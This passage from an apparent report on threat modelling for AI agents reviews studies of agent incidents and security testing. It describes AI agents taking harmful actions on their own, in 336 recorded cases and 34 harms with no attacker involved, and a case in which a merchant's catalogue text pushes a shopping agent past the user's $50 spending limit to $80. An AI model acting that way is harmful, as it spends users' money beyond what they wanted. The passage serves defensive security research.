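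In one of these attacks, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that the purchase may need a limit of $80. A weakened consent check lets this through, the user approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges $80. The user never wanted to pay that much, but every digital signature is valid, so a review that checked only the signatures would find nothing wrong.

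Kumar and colleagues started from 487 published incidents and demonstrations and mapped them to OWASP's list of risks for agents. They judged 451 to be within the list's scope, and all of these fitted at least one of its ten risks. The researchers warn that this coverage doesn't validate the list. They assigned the categories afterwards, often by automatic rules, and 350 records fitted more than one. Some categories are also very loose. Kumar and colleagues count attackers' own agents as "rogue agents", while Schneider's talk uses the term for agents that nobody approved but everyone relies on.

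Their records are more useful for showing what a threat model should include. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the harmful or unsafe action itself. Real harm followed in 81 of those cases, and 34 of the 81 involved no attacker. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because they depend on which cases people publish. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents. Even so, the 34 cases without an attacker are a good reason not to limit a threat model to attacks.

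Leath and Huang report that TITO, a tool they made, found nine threats in a typical agent with five tools. It also linked several of them into a path from a user's message to shell commands and the database. They don't say how many threats it missed or how many of its warnings were false alarms.

Tests of attacks that unfold slowly are especially scarce. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that span multiple sessions. Das and colleagues' tests of planted emails cover such attacks, but they measure how well agents and defences resist them, not whether an analyst would have predicted them.

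A better test would be to have several teams write threat models for the same agent before its release, each using a different method, and later check which attacks and accidents each team had predicted. That would require detailed reports of what went wrong. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, points out that there is no standard yet for reporting security incidents involving agents.
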